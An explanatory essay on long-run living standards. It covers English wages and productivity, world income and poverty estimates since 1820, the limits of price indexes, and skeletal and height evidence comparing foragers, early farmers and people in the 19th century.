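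Bouscasse and colleagues used the plague years to choose α, so those years cannot confirm the equation. The later recovery is a better test. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and as it grew back, wages fell again along nearly the same line. By the 1630s, both population and wages were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If people had become much more productive between 1300 and the 1630s, the same number of people would have earned more.

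The evidence for the second step is weaker. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 116 years to recover half its losses if the working year varied as Humphries and Weisdorf think, and 354 years if it did not. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for many generations. If the working year did vary, even productivity growth of 3 percent per decade would eventually keep wages at about twice their level without growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think this can explain long periods of prosperity such as those in ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age.

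A Malthusian past need not have been uniformly poor, and the choice of starting date affects income comparisons as it does other measures. Income alone also cannot measure welfare. English labourers were relatively well paid in the 1450s largely because plague had killed so many people, and average income excludes those who died.

### When growth began

If wages and population move along a fixed line while productivity is constant, movements away from the line reflect changes in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues used this relationship to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. They found no growth before 1600, growth of about 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800, and about 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860.

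These small rates accumulate. Twenty decades at 2 percent multiply productivity by 1.02^20, or 1.49, and five decades at 5 percent multiply it by 1.28. The combined gain is about 90 percent, close to the paper's estimate that productivity was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Few people would have noticed the early growth. Someone who lived for 60 years in the 17th century would have seen productivity rise by about 13 percent, a smaller change than many individual bad harvests caused.

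The rate for the middle period could plausibly be from 1 to 4 percent, and the later rate from 3 to 8 percent. If the working year grew longer, as Humphries and Weisdorf argue, the central estimates become 3 and 6 percent, and the cumulative gain rises to about 140 percent. Other economic historians have reached quite different results. Gregory Clark's figures imply that English productivity was no higher in the middle of the 19th century than in the 15th, while Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Clark to an error that created a false drop in the 1540s in his best-known series.

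The figure of 5 percent also understates how much changed in the Industrial Revolution. Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal supplied 7 of the 65 petajoules of energy that England and Wales used in 1560, and 1,689 of the 1,835 they used in 1850. As land became less important, population growth pushed wages down less. Bouscasse and colleagues treat this as a structural change in the economy, separate from productivity. When they leave it out of their model, their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 rises to 16 percent per decade.

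Productivity growth did not always raise wages. Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although people were producing more from the same resources. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues think rapid population growth held wages down, as the Malthusian model predicts. The two explanations are compatible, and Humphries and Weisdorf do find that the share of income going to labour was lowest during early industrialisation. But their data on annual contracts show incomes rising over most of the 18th century, so part of the apparent stagnation may come from using day wages to estimate incomes.

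This evidence slightly changes the picture of millennia of stagnation followed by a sharp turn in the 19th century. In England, the turn followed two centuries of slow growth, which in turn followed at least three and a half centuries without growth. The evidence still gives little support to the idea that accumulating knowledge had always made ordinary people richer.

### World income since 1820

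The main source for the rest of the world is the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. The latest release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that world GDP per capita rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020. It became nearly 14 times as large, growing by an average of 1.3 percent a year.

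To compare incomes between countries, researchers collect prices in many countries in one benchmark year and use them to convert local money into international dollars, which buy the same amount everywhere. They then work backwards from that year using each country's growth rates. If a country's income per person was $10,000 in the benchmark year and had grown tenfold since 1820, its income in 1820 is calculated as $1,000. If a new price survey lowers the benchmark figure to $7,000, the 1820 figure falls to $700, even though the survey provides no new evidence about 1820.

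An error of this kind changes every year's income figure by the same proportion, so it distorts comparisons between countries but leaves each country's own growth rate unchanged. An error in the growth rate is worse for comparing eras. If the country grew only fivefold, its income in 1820 was $2,000, and the original figure understated it by half.

China shows how the two errors can combine. With prices from 2011 and official growth rates, Chinese incomes between 1890 and the early 1950s come out well below subsistence, which cannot be right for a population that survived. Bolt and van Zanden replaced the official rates with lower ones by the economist Harry Wu, according to their notes, which Our World in Data reproduces in *GDP per capita*. Slower growth since the 1950s implies that incomes were higher at the start.

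Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compared several ways of choosing benchmarks. They kept 1990 prices as the basis for earlier incomes and adjusted growth between 1990 and 2011 so that the series meets the 2011 prices. They also added a benchmark from 1907–1909, when American income was 26 percent above British income. Working backwards from that benchmark implies that the two countries had equal incomes in 1880, whereas Maddison's original figures had the United States catching up only in the early 20th century.

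Data from before 1820 are thin. The database now has about 2,800 estimates for that period, compared with 158 in Maddison's original version, but one country with annual figures from 1300 to 1800 supplies 500 of them. Estimates for whole world regions begin only in 1820. The figures for the year 1, which cover modern countries from Belgium to Iraq, all come from one article about the Roman Empire. The Dutch series covers only Holland before 1807, and the South African series only the Cape Colony before 1900. Using figures from a rich province can make a country's past look too prosperous, although Bolt and van Zanden mark where they switch from a province to the whole country and how they correct for it.

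Few early governments collected the data needed to estimate GDP directly. England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514 are exceptions. For many other places, researchers infer GDP from real wages and the share of people living in towns. Agreement between GDP and wages in these places is weak evidence that either is right, because the GDP estimate is partly based on wages. Any mistake about the length of the working year may also carry over into the GDP estimate.

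Most of these problems are too small to account for a nearly fourteenfold rise. Even if average income in 1820 was 50 percent higher than the estimate, income in 2020 was still about nine times as high. An error of that size could reverse a comparison between 1500 and 1700, because average incomes in those years were much closer.

### What price indexes miss

All of these estimates depend on price indexes, which compare the cost of similar goods at different dates. This works reasonably well over a few years, but over centuries many old goods disappear, and most of what people now buy did not exist at the start. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, explain that statisticians often add a new product to the index years after it appears, when its price has fallen a long way. The index then overstates inflation, so estimates of real income growth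 are too low.

Bresnahan and Gordon illustrate this with a choice between spending $1,000 from the 1893 catalogue of the American retailer Sears, at 1893 prices, and spending it from the 1993 one. Official indexes put 1993 prices at more than ten times their 1893 level. They guess that most people would say they needed only three, five or seven times as much money in 1993 to live equally well. If the right number is five and the official one is ten, real incomes grew by twice the factor that the statistics show.

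But most people would want to spend their first few hundred dollars in 1893, when steak cost 50 cents a pound, and the rest on modern electronics. The correction is therefore smaller for the poor, who spend most of their money on food. This is one reason to trust baskets of bread and beer as a guide to how medieval labourers lived, though not to modern prosperity.

The economist William Nordhaus studied light because people have always wanted it and its quantity is easy to measure. He burned wood and lamp oil and recorded the brightness with a light meter. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he found that 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours of work paid for 52 years of light from such a bulb. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), Nordhaus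 concluded that conventional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since the early 19th century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

British data show a similar fall. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that a million lumen-hours, about what a candle gives in nearly nine years of continuous burning, cost around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. Most of the fall came after 1800. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that by 2000 British GDP per capita was 15 times its 1800 level, while light cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price.

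Income statistics understate growth by far less than a factor of a thousand. A labourer who spent 2 percent of his income on candles would save only that 2 percent if light became free. The larger benefit comes from using more light. By 2000 the average person in Britain used 6,500 times as much light as in 1800, but the last hour of it was surely worth far less than the first. Light is also an extreme case. Bread has changed much less, so an index that includes both is wrong by much less than a factor of 900.

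GDP leaves out most of the work that households do for themselves, which makes growth look too fast. In 1743 the president of Harvard, Edward Holyoake, recorded that his household had spent two days making 35 kilograms of tallow candles. A later family that bought the same candles from a shop would have added more to GDP without having any more light. As people bought more of what they had once made at home, measured income rose faster than consumption.

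The hardest goods to include in a comparison of incomes are those that nobody could buy in the earlier period. Even the richest person in 1800 could not get penicillin for an infected wound, so there is no old price to compare with the new one. Leaving such goods out makes past incomes look more valuable than they were, especially the incomes of the rich, who already had enough food and candles. But survival figures already reflect part of the value of penicillin, so a comparison that adds longer lives to incomes corrected for better medicine would count some of the gain twice.

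## Comparing poverty across two centuries

Average income can rise without the poorest people earning more, so economic historians also estimate how many people could not meet their basic needs. For most of the world, they have household surveys only from about 1981. For earlier years, they estimate poverty from average income, an assumed level of income inequality, and a poverty line.

### From an average income to a poverty rate

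The best-known chart of falling poverty relies on estimates that Bourguignon and Morrisson (2002) published in *Inequality Among World Citizens*. They divided the world into 33 countries and groups of countries, and took GDP per capita for each from Maddison. They then split each population into tenths by income, and split the richest tenth in half. If the poorest tenth receives 2.4 percent of national income, its average income is 10 × 0.024, or 0.24, times the national average. Bourguignon and Morrisson assumed that everyone in an income group had the same income, pooled the groups from all countries, and counted the people below a fixed poverty line.

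A hypothetical country shows how much a poverty comparison depends on the poverty line. In year 1, its population consists of ten equal-sized groups living on $0.60, $0.80, $1.00, $1.20, $1.40, $1.60, $1.80, $2.40, $4.00 and $10.20 a day, an average of $2.50. By year 2, every income has doubled.

| Poverty line | Poor in year 1 | Poor in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 in both years | 70% | 20% |
| $3.80 in both years | 80% | 70% |
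| Cost of necessities: $1.90, then $3.00 | 70% | 50% |

The same growth greatly reduces the share of people below the low poverty line but hardly changes the share below the high one. If the population has also doubled, from 10 to 20 million, the number of poor people falls from 7 to 4 million on the low line but rises from 8 to 14 million on the high one. In the last row, food and rent have become more expensive relative to other goods, so people need more money to meet the same needs.

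Growth reduces the poverty rate quickly only when many people are just below the poverty line. CEPR's *A History of Poverty Worldwide* gives the example of rural Indonesia, where incomes grew 6.3 percent a year between 1967 and 1977 and the poverty rate fell by just under 15 percentage points. Between 1986 and 1996, incomes grew more slowly, at 5.6 percent a year, but the rate fell by almost 36 points.

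Bourguignon and Morrisson set their poverty lines at about $1 and $2 a day in 1985 prices, so that their totals for 1992 roughly matched existing estimates. The share of the world's population below the lower line fell from 84 percent in 1820 to 24 percent in 1992, while the number of people below it rose from 887 million to 1.29 billion. The share below the higher line fell from 94 to 51 percent. Economics and Poverty's *How much progress have we made against poverty* also puts the share of people who were poor in 1820 at about four in five, but it uses the same income distributions, so it is not an independent check.

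For many countries, Bourguignon and Morrisson had no early data on inequality, so they used the income distribution of a similar country. They simulated the effect of measurement errors and found a standard error of less than one percentage point for 1820. That figure greatly understates the uncertainty, because the simulation draws each country's errors independently and they largely cancel out. If GDP estimates everywhere miss part of what peasants consumed, that error does not cancel.

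### What the line should buy

The dollar line began as an average of official poverty lines. In 1991 the economist Martin Ravallion and his colleagues converted the lines of 33 countries into dollars and noticed that those of the six poorest were close to $1 a day. Later versions used the lines of 15 poor countries, which gave $1.25 in 2005 prices and $1.90 in 2011 prices. India was in the original group but had grown too rich for the later one. *Absolute Poverty* (Allen 2017) recounts Deaton's observation that dropping India's very low line raised the average, and so raised the estimated number of poor people in India itself.

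Allen's main complaint is that nobody can tell what $1.90 is supposed to buy. The conversion into dollars uses prices from the whole economy, including goods that poor people never buy. The price of mackerel, for example, affects the figure for landlocked Zimbabwe. He proposed working out the cost of basic needs in each country instead, beginning with the cheapest adequate diet:

minimise p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + … , subject to n₁F₁ + n₂F₂ + … ≥ R for every nutrient

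Here p is the price of each food, F the quantity eaten, n the amount of a nutrient in each unit of the food, and R the amount of that nutrient a person needs. A computer can solve this problem for any list of local prices. Allen's preferred diet supplies 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day, and enough iron and vitamins to prevent the main deficiency diseases.

Besides the diet, his budget covers soap, clothing, lighting, fuel and three square metres of rented space per person. The fuel allowance depends on climate. It is 1.6 million British thermal units a year in Bombay, for cooking, and about 12 million in St Petersburg, where people must heat a room. The budget includes no schooling or medical care. Even so, the rent alone came to $1.76 a day in the United States, which would leave 14 cents of the World Bank's $1.90 for everything else.

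Allen priced this budget in 20 countries for 2011 but made no estimate for 1820. In developing countries it cost about 40 percent more than $1.90 a day on average. In the 17 countries where he could compare the two methods, using the budget instead of the $1.90 line raised the number of people counted as poor by 50 percent. Indonesia's poverty rate was 46 percent with the budget and 14 percent with the $1.90 line, while the rates in sub-Saharan Africa differed little between the two methods.

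One objection is that few people eat the cheapest possible diet. The method identifies the main grain in 11 of 14 developing countries, but for India and China it selects millet and sorghum, although even poor people there also ate a lot of rice and wheat. Allen replies that a poverty line should measure the cost of needs, not tastes. He also cites evidence that food habits raise the cost of calories for Indian migrants by only about 5 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

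### A world series since 1820

*Global extreme poverty* (2021), by the economic historian Michail Moatsos, extended Allen's approach to almost every country and back to 1820. Moatsos used food prices that governments reported to the International Labour Organization between 1924 and 2008, and estimated prices for other years from general price indexes. He then used Allen's results to add the cost of a better diet and of non-food goods. For incomes before the surveys, he still relied on GDP and estimates of inequality.

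By this method, extreme poverty fell from 76 percent of the world's population in 1820 to 10 percent in 2018. It stayed above half until the mid-1950s. The number of poor people rose from 757 million in 1820 to 2 billion in 1995, then fell to 764 million in 2018. Moatsos also calculated a series with the $1.90 line, and that series starts at 79 percent. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2023) presents it.

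| Share in extreme poverty (%) | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 1990 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 73 | 41 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 91 | 43 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 85 | 74 | 45 | 17 | 7 |
| East Asia | 78 | 76 | 82 | 37 | 5 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 69 | 66 | 67 | 47 | 10 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 91 | 91 | 70 | 58 | 37 |

In Asia, where most people lived, the poverty rate was no lower in 1950 than in 1900. For most of humanity, the poverty rate began a lasting fall only after 1950, so a world average that falls steadily from 1820 describes Europe and its settler colonies much better than it describes the majority.

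The early poverty figures are weak. Moatsos gives every region's estimates for 1820 and 1870 the lowest of four quality grades. Even with price indexes, his data before 1884 cover on average only 23 percent of the world's population. The estimates of 76, 79 and 84 percent for 1820 all rely on reconstructed GDP, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

Estimates of extreme poverty in Britain vary greatly with the kind of evidence used. Moatsos estimates that 80 percent of people in Britain were extremely poor in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel cite later work by Allen, who used price records and social tables (estimates made at the time of how many families were in each class and what they earned). He put extreme poverty in England at 20 to 30 percent at most in 1290 and 5 to 10 percent in 1688, and found that it had disappeared by the 19th century.

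Both scholars compare incomes with the local cost of necessities, so the dollar line cannot explain the gap. The gap probably arises partly because Moatsos's line for 19th-century Britain is very high, just below $5 a day, compared with about $1.90 for India. Sullivan and Hickel price Allen's far more generous basket, which includes bread, meat and beer, at a little over $4.33. The price conversions differ, but 80 percent still looks much too high for Britain.

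Moatsos estimates India's poverty rate at 65 percent in 1820, while Allen found 23 percent in 1810, using consumption surveys that the East India Company had carried out in Bihar. Bihar may not represent the rest of India. If it did, substituting Allen's figure for India would by itself lower Moatsos's world poverty rate for 1820 from 76 to about 67 percent.

### Was destitution normal before 1800?

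The dispute became public in 2019, when Hickel wrote to Pinker that the history of poverty was more complex than Pinker and Bill Gates had acknowledged. Hickel objects that early GDP figures miss much of what people gathered from common land or produced for themselves. In the invented country above, counting 50 cents' worth of unrecorded food and fuel per person would lower the poverty rate in year 1 from 70 to 40 percent. If people had lost those goods by year 2, poverty would really have fallen from 40 to 20 percent.

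Roser and others reply that historical GDP estimates are meant to include home production. This is a good answer for crops, because an estimate based on acreage and yields includes grain whether a family sold it or ate it, but a weaker one for firewood, fish and grazing on common land, which left fewer records. GDP can also rise during a disaster. Sullivan and Hickel point out that Indian GDP per capita grew by 27 percent between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions of people and life expectancy fell by a fifth.

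Hickel also objects that the usual poverty line is too low. Moatsos (2022), in *Long-Run Trends and Confidence Intervals in the Cost of Basic Needs*, likewise writes that extremely frugal lines are becoming irrelevant by present-day standards. A higher line can weaken the case for recent progress, as in the example, but it also classifies more people in the past as poor, so it doesn't support the idea that few people were poor before 1800.

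Sullivan and Hickel measured poverty using real wages instead of GDP, assuming 250 days of work a year. At a ratio of 1, an unskilled town labourer's pay just covered the basic needs of a family of four. The ratio was above 1 in European towns for most of the past 600 years, and above 2 in 18th-century Mexico. It fell far lower during conquest and forced labour. In the 1520s, Mexican workers received only 3 percent of the pay needed to cover those needs.

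This is fairly good evidence that near-universal destitution was not the normal human condition, but it does not show that destitution was rare. Sullivan and Hickel report that in modern countries where the ratio is between 1 and 2, an average of 18 percent of people are below the basic-needs line. Where the ratio is below 1, the average is 36 percent. If the same relationship held in the past, the extreme poverty rate was often much higher than today's 10 percent, though much lower than 76 or 84 percent.

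Sullivan and Hickel also argue that the rise of capitalism made people poorer. They date that rise in Europe to about 1450 to 1640, and find that wages and heights then fell. Famine years in Western Europe also increased, from 16 in the 15th century to 61 in the 17th. But their comparison begins when plague had made labour unusually scarce and wages unusually high, so it has the same kind of problem as a chart that begins in 1820.

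Assuming a 250-day working year probably exaggerates the fall because, as Humphries and Weisdorf argue, labourers worked fewer days in the Middle Ages than later. Sullivan and Hickel reply that other historians dispute this and that heights fell along with wages.

The critique *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024) accepts that most people before capitalism were not extremely poor, but rejects the claim that capitalism caused a decline. It counts a country as capitalist once its GDP per capita shows sustained growth. By that test, England became capitalist in the 17th century, the Netherlands perhaps earlier, France and Germany only in the first half of the 19th century, and Spain after 1850. On these dates, most of the fall in European wages happened in societies that were not yet capitalist.

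This definition makes the critique's conclusion easier to reach, because living standards usually look better after a date chosen to mark the start of sustained growth. Sullivan and Hickel's definition has the opposite effect, because it makes colonial conquest part of capitalism from the beginning. More data could settle how many people in 1820 were unable to afford food and fuel, but not which definition is better. The critics and Sullivan and Hickel are now fairly close on that number.

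The economist Noah Smith argues in *Against Hickelism*, on his blog Noahpinion, that a similar assumption distorts Hickel's view of recent decades. He thinks Hickel treats any success of the world economy outside China as a victory for free markets, and so feels obliged to deny that poverty has fallen.

### Poverty since 1980

By 2025 the World Bank was using a poverty line of $3 a day in 2021 prices. Moatsos (2025), in *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s?*, reports that in the Bank's data, extreme poverty by this measure fell from 47 percent of the world's population in 1981 to around 10 percent now, or roughly 800 million people. He objects, as Allen did to earlier versions of the line, that it does not follow what basic needs cost in each place.

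China matters most here because it had over a fifth of the world's people and its prices changed greatly. Its poverty rate, measured by the $1.90 line, fell from 66 percent in 1990 to 19 percent in 2005. Sullivan and Hickel, who value necessities at official prices, report rates of 0.2 percent in 1990, 68 percent in 1995 and 24 percent in 2005. *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* attributes the difference to the state's provision of food and housing and its control of prices. The same measured income bought more necessities before the reforms than after.

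Moatsos doubts that people could actually buy the goods at those official prices. For 1990, he made one estimate close to zero and another close to 100 percent, called both unrealistic, and used their average. Sullivan and Hickel reply that many studies found China's socialist system generally capable of supplying essential goods. That makes a rate far below 66 percent plausible, but hardly one as low as 0.2 percent. Moatsos's average is also a weak estimate, because he considered both figures behind it unrealistic. The fall since 1995 is much clearer. His rate for East Asia dropped from 59 percent that year to 5 percent in 2018.

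The world trend depends on the estimate of poverty in China. ZNetwork's *New data on global poverty*, which also uses the cost of basic needs, reports that about 17 percent of people were extremely poor in 2011, down less than 6 percentage points from 1980, and that their number rose from 1.01 to 1.20 billion. Moatsos's main series is well above 23 percent around 1980. Most of the difference probably comes from China, where he puts the 1980 poverty rate at 53 percent, which means China's poor made up about 12 percent of the world's population. The size of the fall since 1980 is therefore uncertain mainly because nobody knows how poor China was that year.

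The pandemic interrupted the decline. Islam (2024) reports a World Bank estimate that extreme poverty rose from 8.4 percent in 2019 to 9.3 percent in 2020, the largest annual increase since at least 1990. Those figures use an earlier, lower poverty line, so comparing them with the current 10 percent would wrongly suggest that poverty has kept rising.

In Moatsos's series, about half of the world's extremely poor people lived in sub-Saharan Africa in 2018. Nigeria had 121 million of them, almost as many as India, whose population was about seven times as large. The region's extreme poverty rate of 37 percent was close to the low it had reached in 2014, so progress had nearly stopped before the pandemic. If the region's population grows by 2.5 percent a year, the rate must fall to about 29 percent within ten years to keep the number of poor people from rising.

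## Comparing the present with foragers and early farmers

Humans have been foragers for most of their existence, so the claim that life is better now than ever before depends heavily on how foragers lived. People began to farm about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, and people in several other regions later did so independently. Farming let far more people live on the same land. If it also made their lives worse, then one of the largest technical advances in history lowered human welfare.

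About half of foragers' children died before 15, so foragers were clearly worse off than people today in at least that respect. Comparing foragers with early farmers is harder because farmers seem to have lost about as many children, and most of the other evidence comes from bones.

### What archaeologists read from bones

Archaeologists estimate height from the length of the thigh bone or another long bone. Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so adult height reflects conditions in childhood. It also reflects genes. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues note that inherited differences account for about 80 percent of the variation in height within many modern populations.

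Teeth give more specific evidence of childhood illness and hunger. If a child falls ill or goes hungry while a permanent tooth is forming, the enamel may grow too thin and leave a groove that lasts into adulthood. Height and enamel can suggest different conclusions about a person's childhood, and neither shows how that person fared as an adult. *Skeletons in the permafrost* (2026) describes 19 early modern whalers buried on Svalbard, in the Arctic. They were comparatively tall, but 12 had enamel defects and 18 had signs of scurvy, which comes from a long lack of vitamin C.

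Archaeologists also look for clusters of small holes in the skull or the roof of the eye sockets, which they have long interpreted as signs of childhood anaemia. In *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation by scanning the skulls of 375 adults aged about 40 and over among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. About 12 percent had holes in the skull vault and 6 percent in the eye sockets. Neither kind was associated with anaemia in adulthood, though childhood anaemia could still have caused them.

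Holes in the eye sockets were associated with signs of a weaker immune system, including 31 percent fewer B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. But only seven people with these holes had the relevant blood tests. Holes in the skull vault, which are more common, predicted none of the health problems that Anderson and colleagues examined. Many such skulls in a cemetery are therefore weak evidence that the population was unhealthy.

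The average age at death in a cemetery depends on population growth as well as on how long people lived, because children make up a larger share of burials in a growing population. In the invented life table used earlier, the average would drop from 29 to about 22 if the population grew by 1 percent a year, even though nobody's chances of dying at any given age had changed. Farming villages on new land could have grown this fast for a few generations, so younger skeletons in their cemeteries do not prove that farming shortened lives.

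### How a healthier village can leave worse skeletons

In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues described a problem they called the osteological paradox. Bone takes time to react to disease, so an illness may mark the skeleton of someone who survives it for months or years but not of someone who dies quickly. A healthier population can therefore leave skeletons that show more signs of disease.

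Suppose 100 children grow up in each of two villages, and the same infection strikes 60 children in each. In one village the children are underfed, and most of the sick die within weeks. In the other the children eat well, and most of the sick recover.

| | Underfed village | Well-fed village |
|---|---|---|
| Children who fall ill | 60 | 60 |
| Die before the bone changes | 40 | 10 |
| Survive with a lesion | 20 | 50 |
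| Skeletons with a lesion, once all 100 have died | 20% | 50% |

An archaeologist who counted lesions would conclude that the well-fed village was less healthy, although it lost a quarter as many children to the infection. A third village, where only 20 children caught the infection and all of them survived, would have lesions on 20 percent of its skeletons, the same as the underfed village, so the archaeologist could not tell the safest village from the deadliest by the percentage alone.

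McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, review more than thirty years of attempts to deal with the osteological paradox. They trace it to three problems. People differ in frailty in ways that don't show in their bones. Those who died at a given age were probably sicker than those who survived it, so the skeletons of five-year-olds don't reliably represent the health of all five-year-olds at the time. Populations also grow, shrink and move, which changes who ends up in a cemetery.

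One partial remedy is to separate healed lesions from active ones. In medieval London, people with healed lesions on the surface of their bones tended to live longer than their peers, and people with active lesions died younger. Another remedy is to check whether people with a given mark died earlier than people without it. Ancestral Puebloans, in what is now the south-western United States, died earlier if they had enamel defects. But children in medieval Ireland with more signs of stress had survived longer. The same mark can indicate frailty in one place and resilience in another, so researchers have to work out its meaning separately at each site.

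McFadden and colleagues propose simulating populations person by person to learn which combinations of disease and frailty would produce the skeletons found in a given cemetery. They also complain that many researchers mention the paradox but still interpret lesions in the traditional way. This matters for the history of farming because the original case that farming damaged health relied partly on an increase in lesions.

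### Health when farming began

Height largely avoids the problem that lesions take time to form, and several research groups have now measured it in large samples. Earlier studies found that the first farmers in western Europe were shorter than the foragers before them, by about 8 cm among women and 14 cm among men. Marciniak and colleagues found a smaller fall in height when they studied 167 prehistoric Europeans with both DNA and height estimates.

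| Period | People in the sample | Men (cm) | Women (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 23 | 168.6 | 157.3 |
| Neolithic (first farmers) | 46 | 164.5 | 151.0 |
| Copper Age | 60 | 165.5 | 154.8 |
| Bronze Age | 31 | 167.3 | 155.6 |
| Iron Age | 7 | 165.8 | 158.2 |

The DNA matters because migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so the farmers were often not descendants of the local foragers. Marciniak and colleagues compared each person's actual height with the height predicted by a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with height in living Europeans. Relative to their predicted heights, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the earlier foragers. Adjusting for overall ancestry as well reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12 percent of the time.

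The result is suggestive at best. The 23 foragers lived over some 30,000 years, and the scores explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height, so most of the genetic difference between foragers and farmers may remain in the comparison. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) used a sample about four times as large (659 people) and found early farmers only modestly shorter than the foragers just before them. They attributed at least part of the difference to genes.

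The timing of the decline in height also counts against farming as its main cause. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) estimates the heights of 3,507 people from 366 sites in Europe, the Middle East, the Nile Valley, South Asia and China. In most regions, people had become smaller before they began to farm. *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe* (Cox, Ruff and colleagues, 2019) gives average heights for European men of about 174 cm early in the Upper Palaeolithic, during the last Ice Age, and 164 cm in the Mesolithic, the last period before farming. Most of the decline therefore happened while Europeans were still foraging, and comparing farmers with Ice Age hunters would wrongly attribute to farming a change that came thousands of years earlier.

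Changes in height after farming began also differed greatly between regions. In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, men's height fell between 20,000 and 9,000 years ago and then stayed about the same for 6,000 years. In China it barely changed. Both regions domesticated their own plants and animals, and people there combined farming with foraging for a very long time. In South Asia, height kept falling. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* (2019) estimates that men there became about 9 cm shorter, although the skeletons are unevenly spread over time and place.

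Most studies still find declines. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a systematic review that found them in 14 analyses across Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found impaired growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

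*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) gives the standard explanation for these declines. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, suffered more from famine and lived in permanent settlements where infections spread easily. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) raises another possibility for the central Mediterranean. People's bodies may have put less energy into growth and more into having children, so a decline in height does not necessarily mean that people were hungrier.

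According to figures in *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*, enamel defects affected about 40 percent of people along the Nile before farming, 70 percent when it began, and about 40 percent in a later Nubian population. Stock and colleagues found no clear long-term trend in height along the Nile. Perhaps Nile farmers suffered more short crises in childhood and then caught up in growth, or perhaps more of their sick children lived long enough for the damage to show.

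Ancient DNA gives direct evidence about infection. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025) reports a search for microbes in the remains of 1,313 people from the last 37,000 years. Most groups of pathogens appear throughout that period. Pathogens that people catch from animals appear only from about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago, when keeping livestock had become widespread. The first farms are thousands of years older, so herding probably added more of these diseases than growing crops did.

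Northern Europeans were growing taller in those same millennia. Stock and colleagues suggest milk was the reason, because a genetic variant that lets adults digest fresh milk was spreading there. Micó Pérez and colleagues found that ancient people with the variant were taller by 0.20 standard deviations, or a little over 1 cm, though it has no such effect today. The same animals may have brought both better nutrition and new infections, so taller people were not necessarily healthier.

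### Height since 1800

Height is easier to check against other measures in the last two centuries, when records of income exist. Height and income both rose over the period as a whole. Men in Western Europe are now roughly 10 cm taller than men were in the mid-19th century, and the change was far too fast to be genetic.

Income and height did not always rise together. American men born in the decades before the Civil War grew up shorter than men born earlier, although average income was rising, and British records show a similar fall. Economic historians call the American case the antebellum puzzle. Crowded towns, infections that spread along new transport routes, and more expensive meat and milk could all explain it. If so, GDP overstated how well ordinary families were doing.

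Critics reply that the men in the records were not typical. Most measurements come from volunteer soldiers and prisoners, and the kind of man who enlists or goes to prison depends on the economy. Suppose half of a country's young men grew up poor and average 165 cm, while the other half average 171 cm. In a bad decade, 10 percent of each group enlists, and recruits average 168 cm. In a boom, 10 percent of the poor still enlist but only 2 percent of the others do. Recruits now average (10 × 165 + 2 × 171) / 12, or 166 cm. The army's records show a 2 cm fall even though heights in the country have not changed.

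This bias could account for much of a dip of a few centimetres. It matters less where governments measured nearly every young man for conscription, and it cannot explain a long-run gain of 10 cm. A boom lowers the average height of volunteers even if the population's average height hasn't changed, so a fall in volunteers' heights during rapid growth is weak evidence that living conditions got worse.

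### How living foragers eat, work and age

Anthropologists have collected data directly from some recent foragers. For adult lifespan, Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* relies on a 2007 paper by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan. At each age, the foragers they studied could expect to live about as many more years as Swedes of the same age in the 1750s. A forager who reached adulthood therefore had a reasonable chance of growing old. But life expectancy at age 10 has risen greatly in Sweden and elsewhere since about 1800, so even foragers who survived childhood died well before people do now.

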